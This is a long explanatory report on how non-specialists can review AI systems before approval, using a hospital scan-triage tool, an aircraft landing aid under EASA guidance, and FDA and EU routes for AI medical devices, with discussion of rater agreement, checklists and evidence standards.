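After the first 20 studies, Kaiser's raters went through every PROBAST question together and spent two four-hour meetings settling their disagreements. They turned the results into a manual with decision rules for melanoma models, then rated another 22 studies. Agreement on the overall rating rose from 0.07 to about 0.48. Agreement reached 0.78 on the outcome domain but only 0.29 on the analysis domain. A day or two of training made the raters much more consistent but didn't teach them enough statistics, so the hospital should still have a statistician handle the analysis questions.

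Nobody rated the later studies without the training, so practice alone might explain the raters' improvement. *Effect of standardized training on the reliability* has a better comparison, between inexperienced raters who received intensive training in a tool for judging clinical trials and others who received very little. The intensively trained group was closer to the experienced raters on every item, though the difference was statistically clear on only two.

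Written rules seem to improve agreement between reviewers beyond what a meeting alone achieves. *Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal by Human Experts and AI Agents* reports how closely a team appraising medical guidelines agreed in each round. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the team's scores for different areas ranged from −0.09 to 0.66 at first and from 0.43 to 0.81 after a consensus meeting. Once the team had a written workbook, the scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.93, and they stayed about that high in later rounds.

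Written criteria may also help AI graders. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models graded the seriousness of omissions from doctors' notes. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.18 for a pair of models without written criteria and 0.66 for a pair with them. The pairs used different models, so the criteria may not explain the whole gap. The criteria also made the grades more severe.

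Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. Kaiser and colleagues had no independent way to check their ratings, so they treated the group's consensus as correct. They warn that another group might settle on different standards. In *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools*, Saadi, Hasan and colleagues looked at studies that several review teams had rated with the same tool, and found that the teams' consensus ratings varied considerably. Two hospitals with well-trained teams could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same scan tool, even if the reviewers within each team all agreed.

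All the PROBAST figures are for the 2019 version. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with 34 questions, 16 about building the model and 18 about testing it. The split is useful because a sound test can reveal a badly built model, and a poor test can make a good one look better or worse than it is. Moons and colleagues suggest that clinical reviewers at regulators use the tool, and that healthcare staff use it before buying a model. The new questions cover leakage directly, which could make it easier for reviewers to agree on that point, but the judgements about analysis will still be hard.

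### Ticked boxes and first impressions

A checklist covers only the hazards its writers thought of. Any published list probably doesn't include whether alerts reach the phone during network maintenance, so somebody from the night shift would have to raise it. Moons and colleagues describe their questions as the minimum and encourage users to consider anything else that seems relevant.

Weak evidence can also earn a tick. If the hospital's checklist has a box for "tested on both scanners", the tool gets a tick even though it missed 10 of the 45 bleeds on the second scanner. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores AI companies' published safety policies, acknowledges the same weakness. A company can score well for promising an outside audit and then hire an auditor with too little expertise or independence. The scores measure whether a commitment exists, and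 checking its quality would require internal documents and test data.

Once a checklist is public, developers can write a document for each item, so an unusually complete file may show only that they have read the checklist.

Free judgement has different faults, including inconsistency, even among experts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. The rest was disagreement and measurement error, and the experts disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes. They had different but principled views of what an AI system should do in such cases, so an average of their scores could represent a position that none of them held.

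Another fault is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one hears. In one experiment, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what share of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45% when it had stopped at 65. The wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question. The developer's "95% sensitivity" is relevant to the tool, so it will probably influence a reviewer more. A reviewer who starts from 95% and takes off a little for each problem may never get as low as 78%.

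### Scoring apart, then deciding together

The hospital can combine a fixed list with judgement in a way that limits the faults of both:

1. **Fix the minimum items before opening the developer's file.** About a dozen is enough, each with the evidence that would satisfy it. "Sensitivity on each scanner, with the lower end of the interval above 90%" is much harder to satisfy by paperwork than "tested on both scanners". The team marks the few items that no other strength can offset.
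2. **Practise on an old file.** Everyone scores it, and the chair turns each disagreement into a written rule, such as giving the lower score when there is nothing to inspect.
3. **Score separately.** At least two people score each item and give a reason and a page number. "No information" is an allowed answer. They also write down any hazard missing from the list.
4. **Discuss the differences.** The chair asks whether somebody missed a fact, read a rule differently or holds a different view of acceptable risk. New facts can change scores straight away. A gap in a rule needs a better rule. The report should state differences over acceptable risk openly, because further study of the file won't remove them.
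5. **Write an overall judgement.** The team can depart from the scores, but it must name the reason. The report keeps the original scores alongside the final ones, so that readers can see who changed their mind.

Researchers already use many of these methods to assess machine learning. In *A systematic review of machine learning-based prognostic models for acute pancreatitis*, reviewers went through every PROBAST question in weekly training meetings. Pairs of one clinician and one data scientist then rated each model, and a third reviewer settled disputes. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case each read it alone before pooling their doubts.

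The fixed list can probably be short. When researchers applied PROBAST to 102 prediction models, they rated 98 as having a high risk of bias using the full set of questions, and six of those questions were enough to identify 96 of the 98. But because only four models were not rated high, the study provides little evidence on whether the short list would also identify good models.

The evidence that discussion improves agreement is more mixed. In *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, six people judged whether growth lines were present in children's milk teeth. Agreement was 0.28 between individuals and 0.56 between pairs who had conferred. But in *Agreement testing of AMSTAR-PF, a tool for quality appraisal of systematic reviews*, which had 14 appraisers ranging from undergraduates to clinicians, agreement on the overall rating was 0.46 both between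 individuals and between pairs. In the COVID-19 ratings, discussion changed answers to single questions but never the overall rating.

Discussion therefore seems most useful for catching missed facts, and reviewers who have already scored separately can spend the meeting on that. The evidence supports parts of the procedure, mainly the training and the written rules. It measures agreement between reviewers, which is easier to study than whether patients were harmed less, so the hospital should treat the procedure as a sensible guess and check its verdicts against later outcomes.

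### Four possible verdicts

A committee that can only say yes or no will be tempted to say yes to a tool it has doubts about. Four verdicts cover most cases:

| Verdict | When it fits | Example for the scan tool |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The evidence supports the whole claim, and someone with authority has accepted the remaining risk | Both scanners pass, and alerts reach the phone in every test |
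| Approve with limits or an expiry date | The evidence supports a narrower claim | One scanner passes, for reordering the queue only, for 12 months |
| Refuse | The evidence shows that the tool fails the claim, or the risk is unacceptable | The tool flags 35 of 45 bleeds on a scanner |
| Unable to assess | The evidence can't settle the question either way | The tool flags 8 of 9 bleeds on a scanner |

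A system that flags 8 of 9 bleeds could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 57% to 98%, even though the observed 89% looks close to the limit. PROBAST+AI has a similar category, "unclear", for cases where the reported information is insufficient.

A verdict of "unable to assess" should have the same practical effect as a refusal until better evidence is available. Otherwise, a developer with a weak tool would benefit from withholding its data, and managers could read the verdict as permission to go ahead. The reviewer's report should still distinguish the two verdicts, because "unable to assess" calls for more evidence, while a refusal calls for a better tool or a different use.

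#### How sure the team needs to be

The bar should depend on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the team's probability that the tool meets the claim. If the only choices are to approve or refuse, approval has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{\text{cost of a wrong approval}}{\text{cost of a wrong approval} + \text{cost of a wrong refusal}}$$

As long as radiologists still read every unflagged scan within the hour, a wrong approval might do about as much harm as a wrong refusal, so the team needs to be only a little more than 50% sure before approving. If the hospital plans to leave unflagged scans until morning, a wrong approval might do 19 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, and the confidence required rises to 95%.

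Nobody can measure precisely how much harm each mistake does, and the formula shouldn't produce the verdict. It is more useful for making people say which mistake they fear more, and by roughly how much. A wrong refusal is easy to ignore because the patients it harms never learn that a tool might have helped them, whereas a missed bleed produces an incident report tied to the committee's approval. Managers who have already paid for the tool may instead lean towards approving it. The people who know the night shift should estimate the harm from each mistake before anyone sees the scores.

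Limits, such as keeping the one-hour reading rule, can reduce the harm from a wrong approval. An expiry date caps how long a mistake can last, but only if someone collects the figures that would reveal it before that date. If managers renew the approval every year without new data, it is effectively permanent.

The team can approve the tool on the first scanner for 12 months, for reordering the queue only, provided that radiologists keep to the one-hour rule and somebody tests the phone alerts during the next network maintenance. Until that test, staff should watch the queue by hand whenever the network is down. The tool does not meet the claim on the second scanner, so the team should refuse it there. The developer can propose a new threshold, which the team would then have to test on fresh scans.

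## Reviewing a learned component in an aircraft

Like the hospital committee, aviation authorities approve equipment that somebody else designed, and the designer supplies most of the evidence. They have done this for decades and are now adapting their methods to machine learning.

Suppose a company wants to sell a landing aid for small aircraft. A camera films the view ahead, a neural network finds the runway in each image, and a display shows the pilot whether the aircraft is too far left or right, or too high or low. The second issue of EASA's *Concept Paper* includes a similar system, from the company Daedalean, as one of its worked examples.

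*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), from a GE research project for the FAA, describes a similar but more dangerous system. Its cameras and neural networks would keep an aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown by sending corrections to the autopilot. The aircraft system is hypothetical, but the GE team tested a real network that other researchers trained, and the results show what a reviewer would have to deal with.

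### How conventional airborne software gets approved

Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment. For each function, they ask what would happen in each phase of flight if it stopped working or went wrong without anybody noticing. The worst outcome sets the development assurance level, which determines how rigorous the development must be. The levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety, according to The Air Current's glossary.

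The level depends on how people will use the equipment. In clear daylight, a pilot can spot wrong guidance by looking out of the window, so the landing aid might be level C or D. In fog, the same guidance could cause a crash, which would make it level A or B. Paul and colleagues assigned their system to level A because both losing steering and steering wrongly could be catastrophic.

DO-178C, the current edition of the software standard, has 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. At the higher levels, besides tracing requirements to code, engineers measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. If no test reaches a line of code, they must add a test or explain why the line is there.

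A neural network makes it impossible to trace requirements to code and makes the coverage measure useless. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron helps process every input. One photograph of a runway could therefore produce 100% coverage, so the measure can't distinguish a thorough set of tests from a single test.

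### EASA's replacement, step by step

EASA calls its replacement "learning assurance". The applicant (the company seeking approval) has to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network meets its requirements and will handle inputs that were not in its training data. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. EASA adds a second V for the data and training, making a W.

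#### Level of automation and operating conditions

The applicant first classifies the system by how it shares work with people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work in a team with a person, and Level 3 covers advanced automation. The landing aid is Level 1. Paul and colleagues considered their system at Level 2, where a human can override the autopilot, and at Level 3, with no human in control.

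This classification is separate from severity, since people can still die if pilots follow a Level 1 display in fog. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only learned components below assurance levels B and A. The applicant also can't claim a lower level by arguing that the network is only a small part of a larger system. So the company could apply for the daylight version now but would have to wait to apply for the fog version.

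Next, the applicant defines the operating conditions. For the landing aid, these include the runway's surface and markings, the distance, the light, the weather and the camera's position. A pilot or an airport inspector may be better at this than a machine learning engineer, because they know about low sun, snow, parallel taxiways and roads that look like runways from the air.

#### Data

EASA requires the applicant to set standards for the completeness, accuracy and labelling of the data and to check the data against them. The applicant must also keep records that connect the raw images to the exact version of the network in the aircraft.

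Paul and colleagues trained their network on 179,327 images, all from a flight simulator showing one aircraft type on one runway. The simulated camera was on the right wing, but the proposed system has cameras on the nose and both wings. A non-specialist who compared the list of cameras with the description of the data would see that two of the three cameras had no data.

The simulator also saved one image per second as the aircraft moved, so neighbouring images may look nearly the same. A reviewer should ask whether images from one run are in both the training and test sets, which would cause the same leakage as splitting one patient's scans between the two sets. These gaps are acceptable in a research project that was testing a form of argument, but they would be serious in an application for approval.

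#### Training and its verification

EASA's guidance focuses on networks that developers train on the ground and then freeze. The applicant chooses performance measures and tests the frozen network on independent data that reflects the operating conditions. Paul and colleagues report average squared errors, where lower is better, for networks trained on images from different conditions.

| Training images | Error in morning, afternoon and overcast tests | Error in night tests |
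|---|---|---|
| Afternoon only | 3.3 to 3.9 | 68.9 |
| Night only | 58.1 to 71.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | 2.7 to 3.7 | 15.7 |

The report treats the last row as a sign that the combined network generalises well, which is fair compared with 68.9. But the network's error was still four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions, even though a quarter of its training images were night scenes. An auditor who checked only whether the data included night scenes would have passed the network. Pooling all the test images gives an error of about 6.4, which hides the larger error at night.

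The measure also combines errors in the aircraft's distance from the centreline with errors in its heading, so a reviewer can't tell from it how many metres off the aircraft might be. The reviewer should ask for separate figures in metres and degrees and compare them with the runway's width.

EASA also wants a quantified limit on how much worse a network could do on new inputs. A simple textbook version shows why this is difficult. Suppose each answer is either right or wrong and the *n* training images are independent. If storing the network's parameters takes *b* bits, then with probability 1 − δ

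$$\text{true error rate} \le \text{training error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The network in the GE project is tiny, with about 2,300 parameters, or roughly 73,000 bits if each parameter takes 32. With 179,327 training images and δ set at 5%, the square root is about 0.38. Even if the network had made no mistakes in training, this formula could not rule out a 38% error rate on new images. Nobody would expect the network to do that badly, and there are tighter methods. But a non-specialist who sees a "guaranteed" bound should ask a statistician what it assumes and whether it is small enough to matter. Tests on fresh data will usually be more informative.

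#### The aircraft's own computer

Developers train networks on powerful computers, but the aircraft will carry a smaller one. Fitting the network onto it may involve rounding the parameters or rewriting the software, either of which can change the output. EASA requires the applicant to document these changes and show that they haven't made the network worse. A reviewer can ask the applicant to run the same images through both versions and list the largest differences in output.

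The processing before the network matters just as much. In the GE project, software cuts the sky out of each image and shrinks the rest to 8 by 16 pixels. Paul and colleagues warn that test results may no longer hold if the aircraft processes images even slightly differently. If the company later changes the computer, it must work out which evidence to produce again.

#### Safety measures around the network

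EASA expects additional safety measures where nobody can fully explain a network. Paul and colleagues proposed three cameras, each with its own network. The flight computer would announce a failure if all three networks disagreed for ten cycles in a row.

This arrangement would catch three different answers, but it would miss the same mistake made by two or three networks. If all three units use the same network, they could easily fail together at night. Paul and colleagues present the arrangement as a simple illustration and say that other methods exist. A reviewer with no training in machine learning could still ask what happens when all three units are wrong in the same way.

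They could also question the requirement itself. The system must compute the angle between the aircraft and the centreline, but the requirement sets no limit on the error and omits the distance from the centreline, which the autopilot also needs. Without an error limit, no test could show that the system was too inaccurate to meet the requirement, as with the hospital's scan tool.

#### Pilots and monitoring in service

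EASA distinguishes explanations for engineers and investigators from explanations for the people using the system. For the landing aid, an explanation for the pilot might be an outline around the area the network has identified as the runway, so the pilot can see if it has picked a taxiway by mistake. The company should also put pilots in a simulator, give them wrong guidance without warning and measure how long they take to notice.

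Once the system is in service, it must record enough data for the company to monitor its use and for investigators to reconstruct an accident. The company could also save the images whenever a pilot abandons a landing or switches off the display, because those images may show conditions that nobody thought to include in the test.

### What the authority checks for itself

An authority can't repeat all of this work. Under Part 21, the EU's rules for certifying aircraft designs, EASA sets its level of involvement separately for each group of tasks. It considers how likely the applicant is to have missed a problem and how much harm that problem could do, based on novelty, complexity, the severity of a failure and the applicant's record in that kind of work.

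At the lowest level of risk, EASA agrees the plan and then leaves the checking to the applicant. As the risk increases, EASA reads a small part of the evidence, then a large part, and begins to attend tests. At the highest level, it attends many tests and reviews the results in detail.

For the landing aid, the bracket that holds the camera would probably need little attention from EASA, because companies have made brackets for decades. The network would need much more, even in the daylight version, because it is new to EASA and probably to the company. A sensible division of the work might look like this:

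| EASA examines directly | EASA samples | The applicant does |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard assessment and assurance level | Images and their labels | Collecting and labelling the data |
| The operating conditions | Records linking data to the final network | Training |
| The plan for showing compliance | Test results, especially the failures | Most of the tests |
| Any special requirements for the network | Comparisons between the two computers | Monitoring in service |

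The timing of the checks also matters. Authorities usually review airborne software at four points: after planning, during development, during testing and just before approval. If EASA checked the data only at the end and found that the test set had leaked, the company would have to collect new images and test again.

Basing an authority's involvement on novelty works only if the authority knows what is new. An applicant can play down novelty, as Boeing did when it described MCAS on the 737 MAX as an addition to an existing system. A company could similarly present a neural network as an upgrade to its image processing. EASA's inspectors also need to understand what they are sampling, but its guidance recommends only awareness training for them.

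### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The maker of the landing aid has no finished set of rules for machine learning to follow yet. Instead, EASA attaches special conditions to individual projects and records the agreed approach in a document called a Certification Review Item. In 2023 EASA wrote that it was already using its concept papers in certification projects this way.

| Document | Latest standing | Coverage |
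|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 (2024) | In use as guidance, not binding | Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 03 (2026) | Proposed in June; comments closed on 12 August | Adds Level 3 and more kinds of AI |
| EASA's first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March; EASA was preparing responses in September | General standards for Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA's second proposal | Planned for 2026, still to come in September | Rules for each area of aviation |
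| ED-324 / ARP6983, an industry standard | Still a draft in late October | Frozen networks up to assurance level C |
| FAA roadmap (2024) | A strategy without detailed rules | Safety of AI, and AI for safety |
| FAA research report (June 2026) | Research | Methods for assuring airborne AI |

EASA (2026) describes Issue 03 as the last concept paper in its current plan. The paper adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations where no human is present. The binding rules will come later, and a review, *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024), gave the end of 2027 as the target for the rulemaking. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the second proposal will adapt the general standards to particular areas of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the aims of this work, ties the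 rules to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

European and American engineers have been writing the industry standard together since 2019. Its first version will cover only networks that are trained on examples labelled with the right answer (supervised learning) and then frozen, so that they no longer change. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, it will also leave out human factors and information security. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments.

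The standards bodies had aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. The target on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page is now 31 December 2026, and the guide with worked examples has been delayed to June 2027. A reviewer may therefore have the standard for six months before seeing official examples of how to apply it.

The FAA has no equivalent of EASA's Concept Paper. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the agency favours relying on existing certification processes wherever they are adequate and starting with low-risk uses. But on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, it accepts that traditional design assurance is not enough for these systems. The two positions are compatible if a company applies the old standards to the camera and display and provides new evidence for the network, as Paul and colleagues suggest.

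The FAA's June 2026 research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI. It also examines run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks a learned component during flight and can switch to a simpler backup. The research finished in September 2024, so the report is less current than its publication date implies.

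### What the trial projects have shown

EASA developed much of its approach in trial projects with companies. EASA and Daedalean published a report in March 2020 on whether neural networks could be used in safety-critical equipment, then ran a second project from July 2020 to May 2021. EASA also worked with Boeing on a system that steers aircraft while they taxi. These projects gave EASA's staff experience with real designs and let them test whether the guidance made sense. But EASA describes the examples in its Concept Paper as only partial applications of the guidance, and a joint project with a company is not an independent test of the method.

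The best-documented American case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins gave the FAA a paper describing the network, its operating conditions, training data and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed in writing on what evidence would show that the network complied with the rules.

Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude from this that existing processes can certify new machine learning methods. That goes further than the evidence, because agreement on how to assess a product doesn't show that it will pass, and they don't report that the FAA has approved a finished product. One of the three also works for Collins. The project was also deliberately easy, with a level D network whose advice the pilot can ignore. At that level DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor checks of the source code against detailed requirements, so the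 trial avoided some of the hardest problems.

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. No approval of a learned function in a certified aircraft appears to be publicly documented, so there is no record of how such approvals turn out.

Aviation's excellent safety record provides no evidence that EASA's checks on data and training would catch a dangerous network, because the industry earned that record with conventional software, trained pilots, careful maintenance and thorough accident investigations. Some of these will help with machine learning too, especially the habit of reporting failures. Evidence from low-risk functions will also accumulate slowly, since a pilot who ignores a bad altitude recommendation may never report it.

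### Checking the process or checking the behaviour

EASA's framework and the draft industry standard mostly concern how the company develops the network. Non-specialists with a background in audit can check much of this alone. Specialists also depend on these checks, because a good test result is no use if it came from a different version of the network.

Process evidence also has a long history in aviation, partly because no company can run the three billion hours of tests needed to demonstrate the lowest failure rates. But an assurance level under DO-178C doesn't correspond to a failure rate, even for conventional software. Confidence in DO-178C comes from being able to trace requirements to code and from decades of use, and learning assurance has neither that traceability nor that history.

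The FAA's objection to the draft standard is that it pays too much attention to development and too little to the finished network. The agency wants companies to set requirements for six characteristics of the network and show that the installed system meets them:

- how closely its output matches the correct answers in the data;
- how it behaves inside and outside its operating conditions;
- how large an error to expect in use;
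- how much statistical confidence the results deserve;
- how much a small change in the input alters the output;
- how completely the data covers the range of valid inputs.

The standard's developers reply that it already sets requirements for performance as well as process. That answers part of the objection, but the FAA is right that the emphasis should be on performance. The GE project's network was trained on plenty of night images and still did badly at night. A table of results by lighting condition made this obvious, but no audit of the data collection would have revealed it.

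A review of the landing aid should therefore start with the process records, because they take little effort to check and can rule out a weak application early. The company should then show results for each lighting condition, runway type and distance, on the aircraft's own computer, with EASA choosing some of the test flights. If the evidence covers only clear daylight, the approval should be limited to those conditions, and this limit should appear in the manual. The display should also switch itself off when conditions fall outside the approved range, provided the company can show that the system detects such conditions reliably.

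## Reviewing an AI medical device

Medicine has a long public record of how approvals of learned components turn out, which aviation does not have yet. By September 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,600 AI-enabled devices (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). Most are for radiology, like the hospital's scan tool. A hospital is therefore often considering a tool that an official reviewer has already passed, and it needs to know what that review covered.

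### Three routes to the American market

Nearly all AI devices reach American hospitals through a procedure called 510(k). Of the 903 AI devices that Windecker and colleagues examined, 877 (97%) took this route. The company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The procedure doesn't always require a clinical test.

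FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guide to what companies should submit, confirms that an AI device can be equivalent to a predicate without AI if it meets the usual conditions. A device that its maker voluntarily recalled can also serve as a predicate. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argue that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of predicates this way. This is less of a danger for scan-triage tools, because the FDA's rule for them requires accuracy figures for each new tool.

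If a device has no suitable predicate and its risk is low or moderate, the company can make a De Novo request. It has to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. The FDA authorised the first scan-triage tool this way in 2018, and later tools could use it as their predicate. Of the 903 devices, 22 took this route. Two went through premarket approval, the strictest procedure, which is for the highest-risk devices and normally requires clinical evidence. The remaining two were exempt from 510(k).

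The FDA "clears" a device through 510(k) and "approves" one through premarket approval. If a brochure calls a scan tool "FDA approved", the tool was probably cleared, not approved. The chair of the hospital's review can check by looking up the submission number, which starts with K for a 510(k), DEN for a De Novo and P for a premarket approval. The public summary of a 510(k) also names the predicate, the device the FDA compared the tool with.

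### The review team and the file

A lead reviewer, usually from the FDA division that covers the device's medical specialty, runs the review and consults others as needed, such as doctors, statisticians, software engineers and cybersecurity specialists. The arrangement resembles the hospital's own, but the team varies by device. The public summary usually doesn't list the team's members, so a hospital can't tell from it whether a statistician checked the test results.

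The FDA's draft guide gives a good idea of the file such a team would see. The right-hand columns below give a judgement about who could assess each part for the scan tool.

| Part of the file | What a non-specialist could check | Where specialist help matters |
|---|---|---|
| Device description, screens and labelling | Whether the stated use matches the hospital's | Whether staff will misread the output |
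| Risk assessment | Whether it covers delays, missed alerts and the night shift | How likely each failure is |
| Data management | Which hospitals and scanners supplied the data | Whether the labels are right |
| Model description and development | Whether the version number matches the product | Nearly everything else |
| Validation | Counts, subgroups and exclusions | The study design and statistics |
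| Performance monitoring | Who collects the figures, and who acts on them | Which change in the figures should raise an alarm |
| Cybersecurity | Whether somebody is responsible for updates | Whether the protections work |
| Public summary | Whether it agrees with the sales material | Little |

The draft also includes an example "model card", a short standard description of a model. Model cards could help hospitals compare tools, if companies use them.

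The guide's recommendations are not compulsory, and a company may use another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA issued the draft in January 2025 and still hadn't finalised it in October 2026, when it made doing so a top priority for the next 12 months. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The FDA (2026) had asked the public in August how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards, so a hospital considering a chatbot for patients has even less settled guidance to use.

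### Approving updates in advance

A frozen tool gets out of date as hospitals buy new scanners, so its developer may want to retrain the network. A significant change normally requires a new submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the agency agree to certain changes in advance. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* describes these preapproved modifications as replacing separate authorisations.

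According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should have three parts. For the scan tool, they might look like this:

1. **The planned changes.** The developer will retrain the network on scans from two more makes of scanner and may adjust the threshold for each make.
2. **The method for making and testing them.** The developer will test each new version on at least 300 bleeds from patients it has not used before. It will release the version only if the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity is above 90%. It will also report each scanner separately and keep the old version ready in case of trouble.
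3. **An assessment of their impact.** Training on new scanners could make the tool worse on old ones, so the developer will retest those too.

The FDA reviews the plan with the rest of the submission on any of the three routes. The developer can then make the listed changes without a new submission. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that other changes may still need one. A version that also detected broken bones would almost certainly need a new submission.

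With a plan like this, the reviewer is approving a test that nobody has run yet. A non-specialist can judge much of the plan, such as whether the pass mark is a number, who decides to release an update and how users will hear about it. But a statistician needs to check some of the wording. Suppose the plan allows each version to be up to one percentage point less sensitive than the version before. A tool that starts at 95% could fall to 89% after six updates, and every update would have passed. The plan should compare new versions with a fixed limit, or with the version that the FDA originally reviewed. Reusing test scans is also a problem, because if the developer tries 20 retrained networks on the same scans and releases the best, some of that network's score will be luck.

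The hospital's own approval covers version 3 and ends when anyone changes the software, and the FDA's agreement doesn't extend it. The chair should ask for the plan before buying the tool and require notice of each update. The hospital can also keep a set of its own scans that the developer never sees. Running both versions on these scans would show any bleeds that version 3 flagged and version 4 missed, and a radiologist can then look at those scans.

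European law treats planned changes similarly. Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change that the company did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from the association of notified bodies for medical devices, asks for a clearer definition because companies and reviewers already dispute a similar term in medical device law.

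### The European route and the power to examine data

In Europe, most medical software must go through a notified body, which audits the company's quality system and examines the product's technical documentation. The lowest-risk devices don't need this review. Once it has a certificate, the company can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU. The company chooses the notified body and pays its fee, much as Gujarat's factories did with their auditors, but European law requires notified bodies to be independent and places them under official supervision.

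Team-NB writes that notified bodies have assessed AI devices for years as a kind of medical software. In 2024 it adopted a questionnaire for these devices that a group of German notified bodies had drawn up. The questions cover the device's whole life cycle, including the company's staff, the intended purpose, data collection and labelling, training, testing and monitoring after sale. An auditor can use such a list to find missing documents, but it helps less in judging the documents a company does provide. For example, a company can have a written procedure for splitting its data and still put one patient's scans in both the training and test sets.

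The notified body needs to see the data to find such a mistake. Early in 2026, it seemed likely to lose the clearest legal basis for doing so. The European Commission had proposed amendments to simplify the AI Act. For AI in medical devices and certain other products, the draft dropped the references to points 4.3, 4.4 and 4.5 of Annex VII, and to part of point 4.6. Those points set out the notified body's powers over data, tests and the trained model. BSI (2026), itself a notified body, warned that notified bodies would no longer be allowed to review or test data sets for these products, so biases and gaps could go undetected. It asked the legislators to restore the references.

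The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, applies all of those provisions to AI in medical devices. BSI's warning therefore no longer describes the law, and anyone who finds it repeated in an article from the spring can check it against the final Article 43(3).

The power has limits. The rules for AI in products start only on 2 August 2028. A device already on the market by then is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, and the maker can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, which may cover some tools in public hospitals. If a private hospital buys a scan tool in 2027 and the developer never significantly changes the design, a notified body might never examine the tool's data under the AI Act.

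The Commission can also narrow the requirements that the examination checks. By August 2027 it must specify where medical device law already gives equal protection, so that parts of the AI Act can stop applying there. It may limit Article 10, which sets the standard for data quality, but not Article 43, so a notified body could keep its right to see the data even though some of the AI Act's requirements for that data no longer applied. The regulation forbids any reduction in the overall level of protection, but someone will have to decide whether two differently worded laws protect patients equally.

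Using this power will be difficult in practice. Scans are medical records, so Team-NB expects companies and notified bodies will need data protection agreements and secure ways to transfer the files or view them remotely. A notified body that wants to run its own test also needs good scans that the developer has never used.

A hospital that sees a CE mark should ask the developer which law the notified body applied, and whether that body looked at the data or only at a description of it.

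### Fewer staff and more AI devices

The FDA is reviewing devices with fewer people. Between September 2024 and January 2026, the whole agency lost about 21% of its workforce, more than 4,400 people, according to federal figures reported by the trade publication MedTech Dive. The device centre had 2,260 staff in 2024 but left its staff total out of its 2025 report, and nobody else has published an official one. MedTech Dive's article on that report cites an estimate by the news organisation ProPublica that the centre had lost about 22% of its staff.

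Yet the centre authorised 124 novel devices in 2025, up from 120 the year before. Authorisations of AI devices reached 331, the most in any year, according to MedTech Dive's tracker of the FDA's list. The centre also received 21,780 submissions, up from 20,727. If ProPublica's staffing estimate is right, each remaining employee had about a third more submissions to handle.

The figures don't show whether the lost staff were unnecessary or whether the remaining reviewers are approving devices without proper scrutiny. An authorisation counts the same whether the review was careful or missed a serious flaw. The staffing figures don't show how many AI specialists left, and some of the cuts were in communications, training and administration. The remaining reviewers may be working longer hours. The FDA's commissioner has also introduced internal AI tools to shorten scientific reviews, according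 to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA’s list of authorized AI-powered medical devices quietly grows*, but their effect on the quality of device reviews is unknown.

Accounts from people who deal with the centre are more informative, though they come mostly from former staff and from lawyers and consultants who work for companies. They told MedTech Dive that letters listing a submission's deficiencies had become less detailed. In one case, the agency gave a company feedback on its analysis of AI performance, then changed its expectations a year later. A current reviewer knew of several divisions with no team leads left. One former official estimated that training a new reviewer takes two to three years. These accounts are reasons to worry about consistency, but they are weaker evidence that reviews became lenient. One lawyer complained that new reviewers were more cautious than the people they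 replaced.

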